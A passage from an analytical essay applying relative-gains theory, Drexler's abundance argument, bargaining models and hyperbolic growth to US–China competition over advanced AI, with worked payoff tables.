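The proposal depends on each country being able to tell that the other is not hiding a better model. The two countries would need to make sure that no AI project had overtaken the laboratory, but they would not have to watch every project. Goldstein and Salib think this is feasible because the most powerful systems will need large, conspicuous industrial sites. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, though they acknowledge that its inspections broke down amid the war in Ukraine.

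Better methods are much harder to detect than data centres. A secret project with a tenth of the laboratory's computing power could still match it by using methods ten times as efficient. Each government could also give a secret project everything its own researchers learned at the laboratory and add its own discoveries. The spread of ideas between American and Chinese researchers, which Goldstein and Salib count as an advantage, would therefore help secret projects too. If both governments ran one, the laboratory would have to stay ahead of two projects that had nearly all its knowledge.

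Computing power is a good resource to divide because officials can measure it and adjust the shares each year. But equal shares would not guarantee equal gains. One country might have more factories that can use new designs made with it, or armed forces that adopt those designs faster. An institution could measure some of these differences, but governments are likely to hide the military ones.

### Whether there would be time to retaliate

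A victim's threat to retaliate deters cheating only if the victim can still carry it out when it discovers the cheating. This is why Mearsheimer worried most about cheating on weapons, and AI could make the problem worse. Suppose a state that cheats has a probability q of gaining an unbeatable lead before its partner finds out, and then collects 5 in every later round. The threshold rises to

δ ≥ (2 + 3ψ)/[(4 + ψ)(1 − q)]

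At ψ = 0.5, no amount of patience is enough once q is above about 22%, compared with 50% for states that have no concern for position.

The size of q depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast inspectors work. If a secret project had a 5% chance each month of producing such a lead, inspectors who uncovered it after a month would keep q at 5%. If they took six months, q would be about 26%, and cooperation would fail at ψ = 0.5. An inspection schedule that suited missiles, which take years to build, might be far too slow for AI. Links to other issues would not help much, because a state with an unbeatable lead would have little to fear from trade sanctions.

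The joint laboratory would at least reduce the danger. If either China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would still have the latest joint model and about half of the computing power. The cheat's head start would be limited to whatever it had developed in secret. In the repeated game, if this cut the temptation from 5 to 4, the threshold at ψ = 0.5 would fall from 0.78 to 0.71, before allowing for any fall in q. But if AI systems were doing most of the research by then, even a small secret lead might grow before the victim could catch up.

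## The abundance view: a much larger pie weakens the motive to fight over shares

Eric Drexler thinks the size of the gains matters a great deal, whereas Grieco's rule and the neoliberals' patience threshold don't depend on it. In his view, if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, a state with a fair share would have nearly everything it could want, and would be foolish to risk that share in a fight for more.

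Drexler (2018) made this case in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and an essay with the same title followed in 2024. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the economists' term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses the word for futures that almost everyone alive today would prefer to the present.

### From a fixed pie to a thousandfold one

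Suppose states A and B each have 100 units of resources and the total cannot grow. Drexler accepts that their interests are directly opposed, because whatever A gains, B loses. He values resources on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, taking resources from B hurts B more than it helps A, but A still wants more and B still wants to stop it.

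Next, suppose the total grows by half, to 300. Each could have 150. But if A took 90%, it would have 270 and B would have 30, less than a third of what B started with. Drexler thinks the gains from greed would still be large enough to cause conflict. At 3.5% a year, roughly the usual rate for the world economy, growth of 50% takes about twelve years, and governments rarely look even that far ahead.

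If the total grows a thousandfold, to 200,000, an even split gives each state 100,000. Even if A took 90%, or 180,000, B would get 20,000, which is 200 times what it has now. In the talk, Drexler imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. Compared with what A has today, the first 100,000 would be transformative, and the next 80,000 would add comparatively little. Trying to take that extra 80,000 would also make an enemy of B, and a war might destroy the whole expansion. Drexler concludes that A does best by aiming for a division that B will regard as reasonably fair.

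The essay gives two further reasons for restraint. People can satisfy some desires completely, after which more resources are worth little to them. And one party can use information, such as the design of a medicine, without leaving less for another.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar argument about the United States and China. If competing puts the expansion at risk, a state that settles for a smaller share may end up with more than it could expect from trying to win. They also warn that there is no guarantee that states or people would share the abundance. A few owners could take most of it, or governments could regulate much of it away to protect established interests.

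### What a larger pie changes

The logarithmic scale does not support Drexler's claim that a larger share becomes less attractive as the pie grows. On that scale, the advantage of a 90% share over a 50% share is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, whatever the size of the pie. Drexler in effect concedes this in a footnote, but adds that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which one views it.

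He could get this result more simply with a different scale. Economists use an index of relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra money loses value, and the logarithmic scale has an index of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually have an index above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the advantage of getting a 90% share instead of a 50% share is only about 7% as large when the total grows a thousandfold as when it grows by half. Drexler's intuition about the windfall is therefore sound, at least for people who want the money to spend.

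Even on the logarithmic scale, a bigger pie gives A more to lose. Suppose A can either accept half of the pie for certain or try to take 90%, and that a failed attempt returns it to the 100 it started with. The table measures value from that starting point. The last column divides the value of half by the value of 90%, which gives the lowest chance of success that makes the attempt worthwhile.

| Growth of the total | Value of half | Value of 90% | Difference | Chance of success needed |
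|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 5.19 | 0.59 | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 | 92% |

With an index of 1.4, the required chance rises from 46% to almost 99%, and few governments could be that confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, Drexler argues that no state can justifiably expect to win an AI race, because it cannot know what its rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out.

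The result depends heavily on what happens to a state that fails. If A would still get 10% of the enlarged total, the required chance of success is ln 5/ln 9, or 73%, whatever the size of the pie. A larger pie therefore makes A more cautious only if A would lose the new wealth by failing, because a war destroyed it or the victor kept all of it.

The motive to fight also depends on whether states face the expansion as one decision or many, as Drexler acknowledges. Ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024. If A and B split each doubling evenly and A reconsiders every time, a grab is worthwhile with only a 54% chance of success, provided that A loses no more than the latest doubling if it fails. AI will probably raise output over several years, so governments may face something closer to ten small decisions. For abundance to restrain them, they would have to consider the whole expansion each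 time, and few governments plan that far ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that states would have to make the bargain early. They think two countries would both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so they could agree to share before either knows who will win. Once one of them has superintelligence, it is no longer gambling and has no reason to give anything away. The agreement must therefore bind the winner afterwards, and making promises binding is the usual problem under anarchy. They suggest AI might help, for example if each country could verifiably build its automated forces to obey the treaty. But a state that valued power strictly in proportion to its share would be indifferent between a certain 20% and a 20% chance of 100%.

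### Greed and fear

So far A has been choosing between trying to take everything and accepting a guaranteed half. In practice, B might try to take everything too. Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* sets out the choice with invented payoffs, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | Anything from −100 to 100 each |

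Drexler thinks well-informed states that trust each other would choose to cooperate. But if a race is equally likely to end in victory or defeat, the bottom-right cell has an average payoff of 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Winning is worth only 5 more to A than cooperating, so greed plays little part in its choice. The bigger danger is losing 100 by cooperating when B does not. Suppose that seeking domination reduces a state's payoff by 10, which more than cancels the gain of 5 from winning. A then does better by cooperating if B cooperates too, but it has to be about 95% sure that B will. Abundance may therefore greatly reduce greed while leaving most of the fear that the other state will not cooperate.

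### Goods that AI cannot multiply

Drexler thinks some rivalry would survive abundance. States and people also want status, and one can rise in rank only if another falls. He expects great wealth to ease this competition somewhat, because the old rankings could survive while everyone lived well. He is more worried about the desire for power over others, which he calls "problematic" and connects to security.

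The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal goes further in *The Mirage of Abundance*, listed as forthcoming on PhilPeople, and argues that AI cannot end scarcity or bring social harmony by doing so. The argument draws on the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of "positional" goods, which Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Tyssedal's examples are pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. If people still have to compete for such things in a world with powerful AI, they will still have reasons to misuse the AI.

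States have their own positional goods. Taiwan will not get bigger if the world economy grows a thousandfold, and only one country can be the most powerful. Wealth may even make these disputes harder to settle. B could once have paid A to give up its claim to an island, but if A's people already have all the consumer goods they want, B has less to offer. B could still offer computing power or a place in its military alliances, but that would make B less secure.

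This is a good objection to anyone who expects AI to end conflict. It is weaker against Drexler's argument, which requires only that the remaining prizes be worth less than what a state would risk to win them. That seems likely for most positional goods. A country would be unwise to risk a thousandfold increase in its wealth for a higher place in an international ranking, but it might take that risk for territory it regards as part of itself. Drexler admits in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil" and the joy of crushing an adversary.

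### Military power depends on shares

The main objection is that a state's security depends on its power relative to its rivals. Consumption has diminishing returns, so a family with ten houses gets little from an eleventh. But if rival armies grow tenfold, a state's own army must grow tenfold to keep it as safe as before, and abundance lets every state build a larger army.

Grieco's rule ignores the size of a deal, so if anything it makes large deals look safer than they are. The next table multiplies the 50/100 deal while keeping each state's original economy at 100.

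| Gains multiplied by | A's economy afterwards | B's economy afterwards | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| 10 | 600 | 1,100 | 35% |
| 100 | 5,100 | 10,100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 50,100 | 100,100 | 33% |

In the original deal, the two equal starting economies of 100 keep the unequal gains from weakening A's relative position as much. In the largest deal, those economies are tiny compared with the gains, so the division of the new wealth determines the balance of power. If both states spend the same fraction of their output on their armed forces, A's military budget is three quarters of B's after the original deal but half after the largest. The largest deal leaves A in more danger from B, even though it makes A 501 times as rich as it was.

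Concern for position also changes the payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation*. When ψ, which measures this concern, is 0.5, the value of mutual cooperation falls from 95 to 47.5 and the value of winning rises from 100 to 150. The temptation to dominate, which is the difference between the two, grows from 5 to 102.5.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an extreme case. A country that seized the resources of space first could come to dominate the others without attacking them, even if their absolute wealth held steady or grew.

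Security may even matter more to states as they grow richer. With a risk-aversion index of 1.4, the material advantage of taking 90% instead of half almost disappears after a thousandfold expansion, but a 90% share still gives a nine-to-one military advantage, however large the total. So a state that still wanted 90% would want it mainly for safety or for power over others. A rich state can also better afford to turn down a profitable deal that would strengthen its rival.

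MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a more hopeful conclusion from diminishing returns. They cite evidence that societies invest more in safety as incomes rise, and that rising incomes make war less likely. In theory, richer people will pay proportionately more to avoid a catastrophic loss than to pursue an equally large gain, which gives them a reason to avoid war. But a government that regards domination by its rival as a catastrophe will also spend more to prevent it, for example on an arms race. The evidence about war also comes from a world in which economies grew by a few per cent a year, and a sudden change in the balance of power might have quite different effects.

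### Whether defence can protect the poorer state

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler agrees that abundance "doesn't address security", but he denies that a state's safety must depend on its share of resources. State B's wealth threatens state A only if B can use it against A. If A's defences could stop any attack by B, A could let B have two or nine times its wealth without worrying.

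*Coercive Cooperation* bases this on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that states frighten one another less when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defence has the advantage over attack. Drexler thinks AI could bring about both conditions. It could help inspectors identify weapons without revealing legitimate secrets, and design and build defences on an enormous scale.

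In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler proposes that states jointly deploy far more defensive systems than offensive ones, and verify that they have done so. This can work even if defence is no cheaper than attack, but verification is essential. Suppose A has 10% of the world's output and B has 90%, and stopping an attack costs as much as making it. If B spends 5% of its output on offensive weapons, A must spend 45% of its own to stop them. If inspectors can hold B to 1%, A needs to spend only 9%.

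Abundance does help A. After a thousandfold expansion, 10% of the total is 20,000, so A could spend 45% of its output on defence and still have 110 times its present income. But B could also spend much more without hardship. If B put half of its output into attack, it would be spending four and a half times A's entire output. Even if A spent everything it had on defence, it would be safe only if defence cost less than about a quarter as much as attack.

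MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. They also expect that an industrial base many times larger could produce a nuclear arsenal larger by a similar factor. Neither point proves that defence would lose, since AI might change the relative costs. But Drexler would need to show that defence could win in each important field, because a state that could stop every missile but not an engineered disease would not be safe.

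Jervis's other condition, that defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, may be harder to meet. A perfect missile defence would let its owner attack first without fearing retaliation. AI that finds flaws in software is just as ambiguous, and inspectors who examine it cannot be sure how its owner will later use it. Verification would have to cover uses as well as equipment, which would probably require far more intrusive inspections than governments have accepted so far.

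Weapons that nobody has invented yet are also a problem. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler relies on what he calls a truism, that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which AI could prevent by monitoring gene synthesis everywhere, even if nobody could stop it once it had started. But B would have AI too, and in the case above it would have nine times as much to spend on finding a way around A's defences. B would also have to consent to monitoring inside its territory. Drexler recognises that such monitoring could be oppressive and would need governing, but his truism does not explain why the stronger state would accept it.

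The two states would also have to reach this position without exposing themselves. If B finished its defences a year before A, it could attack during that year with little fear of the consequences. Foreseeing this, A might strike before B finished. Drexler therefore wants the states to deploy defences together and in stages, and expects AI to help plan them. He thinks the change could take years, or only months if AI advances quickly. A faster change would give inspectors less time to check each stage before the next began.

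Nobody has yet shown that such a system would work, and Drexler's 2024 essay leaves the subject for further investigation. If it did work, A would lose its main reason for having a positional weight above zero and could sign the 50/100 deal at any size. Without reliable defences, A would have to estimate how likely B was to use force.

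## The conditional view: force and the number of states decide which gains matter

Whether B would use force depends partly on what it could expect to gain from a war, which is the deciding factor in Powell's 1991 model. In the model, two states can trade with each other and can also fight. Each cares only about how well off it ends up, so neither minds the other's success in itself. But a state's gains from trade affect its chances in a later war.

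Before signing a deal, A therefore has to work out how strong the deal would make B, whether B would then attack, and how A would do if that happened. A wants the same thing in every case, but its decision depends on the losses B would expect from fighting. If those losses are small enough for B to attack, A may refuse a deal that would have made it richer, just as one of Grieco's defensive positionalists would. If they are so large that B would keep the peace anyway, B's larger gain can't hurt A, and A signs.

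The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains this with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a firm wants as much profit as possible, whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors. They attribute a monopolist's higher prices to its market rather than to different desires. Unlike anarchy, the losses from fighting vary, so they can explain why the same two states cooperate in one decade and not in the next.

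### When B would attack

Suppose A and B sign the 50/100 deal, which leaves A with 150 and B with 200, and B then considers conquering A. (This example is much simpler than Powell's model, and its numbers are invented.) Suppose the odds of victory equal the ratio of the squares of the two states' wealth. B's odds are then 200² to 150², or 16 to 9, so it wins with probability 0.64. If the winner takes everything, B expects 0.64 × 350, or 224, less the costs of the war. It already has 200, so it attacks only if the war would cost it less than 24, about 7% of the two states' total wealth.

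Without the deal, each state has 100 and would have an even chance of winning 200 in a war. War is then worth 100 minus its costs, so neither side attacks. An even split of the gains, with 175 for each, is just as safe.

It is less obvious whether A would sign. If war would cost each side 20, B attacks, and A can expect an average of 0.36 × 350 − 20, or 106. That is slightly more than the 100 it would have without the deal, so a state that cared only about its average wealth would sign. A refuses if the war would cost it more than 26, which is likely if the fighting takes place on its territory. It also refuses if it would rather keep its 100 than accept a 64% chance of being conquered in return for a slightly higher average, as most governments surely would.

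The next table shows how B's temptation changes with its share of the total.

| B's share of total wealth | Chance that B wins | B attacks if war costs it less than this share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Never attacks |
| 55% | 60% | 4.9% |
| 57% (the 50/100 deal) | 64% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 69% | 9.2% |
| 75% | 90% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 99% | 8.8% |

B's temptation to attack peaks when B has about three quarters of the wealth, then falls because A has little left to take. If war would cost B more than about 15% of the total wealth, B would not attack however the gains were divided, so A could judge every deal by how much A itself gained.

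B is tempted to attack because its chance of winning is higher than its share of the wealth. If the odds were proportional to wealth, B would win with a probability of 4/7 and expect 200, so it would have no reason to fight, however low the cost. If the odds were proportional to the cube of wealth, B would expect 246 and would attack at any cost below 46. So A needs to know how decisive a modest lead would be in a war, as well as what the war would cost.

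Increasing total wealth does not help A. If everything is multiplied by 1,000, B still wins with a probability of 0.64, and its threshold is still 7% of the total. If war destroys a fixed fraction of what states own, B is as tempted to attack as before. But if the costs of war do not grow with wealth, B is far more tempted, because a war that costs 30 will deter a state that stands to gain 24 but not one that stands to gain 24,000.

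The thousandfold version of the deal is worse for A than this simple scaling, because the starting economies stay at 100, so B's share rises to two thirds. B would then win a war with probability 0.80, and would attack if the war cost it less than about 13% of the total. A war that cost B a tenth of the total would deter B after the original deal but not after the thousandfold one.

These figures assume that B values its last unit of wealth as much as its first. If B instead values wealth on Drexler's logarithmic scale, it is much more cautious. Suppose the winner takes 90% of the total and the loser keeps 10%. A war that would leave B with either 315 or 35 is then worth the same to B as a guaranteed 143, so B would keep its 200 and stay at peace even if war cost nothing. As before, this reassures A only if B wants wealth to spend rather than power.

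The source of the gains also matters. If the 150 of new output came from trade between A and B, a war would stop the trade and destroy much of what B hoped to win. With all 150 gone, B would be fighting over 200 and would expect only 128. Even a loss of 38 would remove B's incentive to attack. But if the gains came from AI methods that A had shared, B could keep using them during the war. Trade in goods therefore gives A some protection that sharing technology does not.

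A nuclear war would destroy far more than 15% of the wealth at stake. On this reasoning, the United States and China should worry fairly little about each other's gains, unless AI gave one of them a way to fight with little loss to itself.

### Concessions and preventive war

B might get what it wants without fighting. If war would gain it up to 24, A could hand something over instead, and both would avoid the costs of war. But wealth and territory also add to strength, so each concession lets B ask for more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this with two states that bargain over territory in successive periods, where the division in one period sets the military odds in the next. War does not occur in the model if the odds change continuously with territory, so that a slightly larger territory never produces a sudden jump in the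 chance of winning.

That kind of peace could be very bad for A. Suppose that war would cost B 10, that B considers only the current round, and that in each round A concedes just enough for B to prefer the offer to fighting at once. After the 50/100 deal, A's wealth falls from 150 to 136, then to 111, 72 and 32, without any fighting. (A more patient B might accept smaller concessions at first, knowing that larger ones were coming.) If A foresaw these losses, it would refuse the deal, even though accepting it would never have led to war. A long peace between two states is therefore weak evidence that they can ignore relative gains.

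Fearon's condition may not hold for AI. If some level of capability let a state disarm its rival, the last small step to that level would produce the kind of jump the condition rules out. A might then be willing to make every concession except the one that let its rival take that step.

Refusing a deal also helps A only if B needs the deal to grow. Suppose B will double its economy to 200 through its own research while A stays at 100. In a war today, A has an even chance of winning 200. In a war after B has grown, A has a 20% chance of winning 300. If war costs each side 20, fighting now is worth 80 to A and fighting later is worth 40. B would attack once it had grown, so A has a reason to strike first, and under anarchy no promise from B can remove that reason. This case is a problem for the view that relative gains are about which agreements to sign, because much of the growth from AI would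 need no agreement with a rival.

### Spending the gains on defence

A could also use its gains to defend itself. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues that neorealists overlook that states can arm in response to a threat. A state is better off trading if defending itself takes less than its whole gain.

In the 50/100 deal, suppose each state spent 5 on its armed forces beforehand, and B now spends 10. A can match this and still have 140 left for other purposes, compared with 95 before. If the odds of victory depend on military spending, equal spending makes them even, and B has no reason to give up what it has for half of the total.

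A loses by signing only if matching B's added military spending takes more than A's entire gain of 50, which would require B to put more than half of its own gain of 100 into its armed forces. If B put in only 5%, A would still profit unless B gained more than twenty times as much as A. Morrow concludes that relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals.

The same arithmetic suggests a way to measure the positional weight, which critics said Grieco had not provided. If B turns a fraction f of its gain w into military power and A has to match it, A's gain of v shrinks to v − fw. This is the rescaled version of Grieco's formula, with f in place of ψ. The fraction might be around 0.05 for soybeans and close to 1 for computing power that B could switch to military work at any time. When f is close to 1, A should refuse almost any deal that gives B the larger gain.

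Morrow's argument assumes that A can buy what it needs in time. That is reasonable for tanks and aircraft, which take both sides years to build. But A might be unable to match a new cyberweapon at any price if only B's researchers knew how to make one. If B can turn its gains into military power in weeks and A needs years to respond, a large military budget will not help A much.

### Which games concern for position can spoil

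Powell tried to explain why states care about relative gains. Snidal asked how much harm this concern does once states have it, and found that the answer depended on whether they faced a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

The next table illustrates this with invented payoffs, for games played once. Each state again values its own payoff minus ψ times the other's.

| Situation | Payoffs before any concern for position | Value of ψ above which cooperation fails |
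|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each if both cooperate, 5 for a lone defector | Already fails at 0 |
| Stag hunt with a modest stag | 4 for half of the stag, 3 for a rabbit | 0.25 |
| Stag hunt with a large stag | 10 for half of the stag, 3 for a rabbit | 0.70 |
| Choosing a common standard | 4 for the state whose standard wins, 3 for the other, nothing without agreement | 0.75 |
| A policy that mainly helps the state adopting it | 2 for that state, 1 for the other | Never fails |

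The fourth row could represent two governments that want compatible rules for reporting AI accidents but each prefer their own. At ψ = 0.5, the government that gives way gets 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, while the other gets 2.5. Giving way is now much less attractive than winning, but still better than having no common rules. As concern for position grew, the two governments would argue harder over whose rules to adopt long before they gave up on agreement.

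The policy in the last row is worth adopting whatever the value of ψ, because the other state never gains more than the state that adopts it. For example, a government that improves security at its own data centres also makes it less likely that criminals will steal a dangerous model and use it elsewhere. If the policy instead brought 1 to the adopting state and 2 to the other, it would no longer be worth adopting once ψ passed 0.5. The two stag hunts differ for a similar reason. Snidal's finding is therefore reassuring for agreements in which each side gains a lot compared with what it could get by acting alone, but less so for other agreements.

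### Why more states make a difference

Snidal also found that extra competitors weaken the concern, which makes sense if a state compares itself with the average of all the others. Among n equal states, a deal that gives one partner w raises the average of the other n − 1 states by only w/(n − 1), so the state puts a weight of ψ/(n − 1) on that partner's gain. This is an illustration, and Snidal's own model may weight partners differently.

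When ψ is 0.9 and there are no other states, A values the 50/100 deal at 50 − 90, or −40, and refuses. If a third equal state exists, the weight on B falls to 0.45, so A values the same deal with B at 50 − 45, or 5, and accepts. The next table applies the same weights to the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the neoliberal section, with each pair of states playing separately.

| Number of equal states | Weight on each partner's payoff | Lowest δ for cooperation | Rounds expected |
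|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.2 |

States with no concern for position need a δ of 0.50, so among eleven states, even a strong concern for position makes cooperation only slightly harder. Most of the improvement comes from going from two states to three.

With several states, concern for position can be a reason to cooperate. Suppose A, B and C can each make a deal with either of the others, and each deal adds 50 to both partners. If B and C sign with each other and A stays out, A gains nothing while the others gain an average of 50, an outcome A values at −45. If A also signs with B, that value rises to −17.5, and if it signs with C as well, it rises to 10. A could stop B from gaining by refusing to sign when the two were alone, but with C available as a partner, B gains anyway,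 and refusing mainly leaves A behind.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, used similar reasoning to predict that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, because with several major powers and shifting alliances, a state was unlikely to make itself safer by cooperating less. Liberman also expected relative gains from trade to be small between the countries that threatened each other most, and warned that economic conflict can make a potential threat worse. A would then have to consider whether refusing B's deal made B more likely to attack. Powell's logic leaves this out if only B's strength counts. Liberman's prediction about cooperation seems to fit advanced technology less well, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

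A third state can also make war less attractive. Suppose that after the 50/100 deal, C has 100 and would fight on A's side. B, with 200, would then face a combined 250, and its chance of victory would fall from 64% to 39%. Even if victory gave B everything the three states own, it could expect only about 176 from war, less than the 200 it already has. A could then accept larger gains for B, as long as it was confident that C would help.

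### Realist replies

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

The second criticism seems right but limited. A richer partner could still withhold supplies or outbid A for allies, so making war very destructive would lower A's positional weight but might not bring it to zero. But if war is very unlikely, A seems to have little reason to give up large gains to avoid such pressure, since it could spend some of those gains on other suppliers.

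The complaint about Snidal also partly applies to the illustration above, which assumes that all the states are the same size and that A worries equally about a gain by any of them. A realist would reply that A worries about whichever state could conquer it, and that having ten harmless neighbours doesn't make that state less of a threat.

Snidal responded with a further proof, meant to show that a larger number of states reduces the effect of relative gains even without the assumptions Grieco objected to. Powell's reply discussed the merits of different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. Grieco and colleagues record that both Powell and Snidal presented their work as part of a theory that takes account of context and borrows from both realism and neoliberalism. The original argument, by contrast, was over which school was right about what states want.

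Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged the result about numbers on different grounds. Mosher argued that states compare percentage gains and that new states now arise when existing ones break up. Under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

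Suppose, for example, that A and B each have 200, and a deal adds 10 to A and 20 to B, or 5% and 10%. Using percentages, A values the deal at 5 − 10ψ. B then splits into two states of 100, and one of them offers A the same deal. The partner now gains 20% instead of 10%, but A puts only half as much weight on that gain, so the deal is still worth 5 − 10ψ. The larger percentage cancels the effect of the extra state. This assumes that half a country can gain as much from the deal as the whole country did, which will often be false.

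Mosher's argument yields predictions about break-ups, such as the Soviet Union's, and mergers, such as the European Union. It applies less to AI, where a state is more likely to become important by building up its capabilities than by splitting off from another state. But measuring gains in percentages could matter a lot when a small AI power deals with a large one, because the same number of new chips might double the small power's stock and barely change the large one's.

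### Two AI powers or many

The competition over AI involves more than two states, although the United States and China lead it. Many other countries have capable researchers and large data centres, and some control supplies that both leaders need. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

The number of states does not by itself decide which gains matter, because a government watches some states more closely than others. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists expect a government to worry most about a powerful and antagonistic rival.

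Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has half of the world's AI capability, China has 30%, and five other states have 4% each. If the United States divides a ψ of 0.9 among the others in proportion to their capability, it puts a weight of 0.54 on China's gains and about 0.07 on each smaller state's. It would then refuse the 50/100 deal with China but accept it with any of the other five. In the repeated game, its threshold for cooperation is 0.80 with China and 0.54 with each of the others. If all seven states had equal capability, the threshold would be 0.59 with every partner.

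This fits Snidal's qualification of the main result, that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest. The two leading states might each make many AI agreements with smaller countries and very few with each other.

The smaller states could also join the leaders' camps. If three of the five sided with the United States and two with China, the two blocs would hold 62% and 38% of AI capability. Each bloc would then direct all its concern for position at the other, and the threshold would return to 0.96. So having many AI powers lowers the stakes only if they are willing to deal with both sides. Liberman's argument depended on this flexibility, and an ally that relies on American protection or Chinese trade may have little of it.

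The number of states that matter also varies between parts of AI. When only a few countries can supply something, as with the most advanced chips, a government can deny it to a rival by persuading the other suppliers to join in. That is close to the two-state case, in which refusing a deal stops B from gaining. Published research and models that anyone can download are at the other extreme. If A won't share a method that B can get from five other sources, A gives up its own gain and barely slows B down. One would therefore expect governments to guard chips and their most advanced unreleased models more closely than older software.

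Having more AI powers would make some agreements harder to reach. A trade deal works with two parties, but a limit on training dangerous systems may fail if a single capable state ignores it. If each state had a 5% chance of cheating, two states would both comply about 90% of the time, but ten would all comply only about 60% of the time. The two leading states might then refuse to restrain themselves because of a third, even if they worried less about each other than before.

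The present distribution of AI capability may not last. If followers can catch up cheaply, more states will reach the frontier, and each state's gains will matter less to the others. If an early lead compounds, the smaller powers will fall too far behind to be compared with the two leaders, who will have stronger reasons to watch each other's gains.

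## Whether an early AI lead grows or fades

A government can tolerate falling behind if it expects to catch up. If B gets ahead of A in AI for two years and A then catches up, A has to worry only about what B might do in those two years. But if being ahead helps B get further ahead, a small relative loss today can become a large and permanent one. The neoliberals' repeated game leaves this out because every round has the same payoffs. Neorealists' alarm at a modest gap makes much more sense if the gap will grow.

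### How growth could widen a gap

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, just by growing faster than everyone else. Davidson calls the essay speculative.

Under ordinary exponential growth it could not. If two economies both grow at 5% a year and one starts 25% larger, it stays 25% larger. Advanced AI could change this because an economy could turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, which would buy still more labour, and the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic curve:

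Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time in years, and k is a growth constant unrelated to Grieco's k. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current size, so a larger economy grows by a larger absolute amount. Suppose k is 0.05, the leader starts at 1, and the follower starts at 0.8.

| Year | Leader's size | Leader's growth rate | Follower's size | Follower's growth rate | Leader's size divided by follower's |
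|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.8 | 4% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 1.33 | 7% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 5 | 25% | 2.22 | 11% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 20 | 100% | 3.33 | 17% | 6 |

Under the formula, the leader's size reaches infinity in year 20, so the formula can only describe growth until an input such as energy or raw materials runs short.

The follower gains in absolute terms, since its economy more than quadruples in 19 years, but its share of the combined total falls from 44% to 14%. Throughout, it reaches each size exactly five years after the leader. On this curve, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's is always 1 plus the lag in years times the leader's current growth rate. In year 19 that is 1 + 5 × 100%, or 6. If the follower were only six months behind, the ratio in that year would be 1.5.

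The same curve makes the 50/100 deal look much worse to A. In the next table, B grows at 5% a year just after the deal, and both economies then follow the curve. The last column shows how low A's positional weight, ψ, must be for A to prefer the deal, if A judges it by the two economies' sizes in that year.

| Years after the deal | Each economy without the deal | A with the deal | B with the deal | A signs if ψ is below |
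|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 133 | 240 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 167 | 375 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 190 | 522 | 4,000 | 0.09 |

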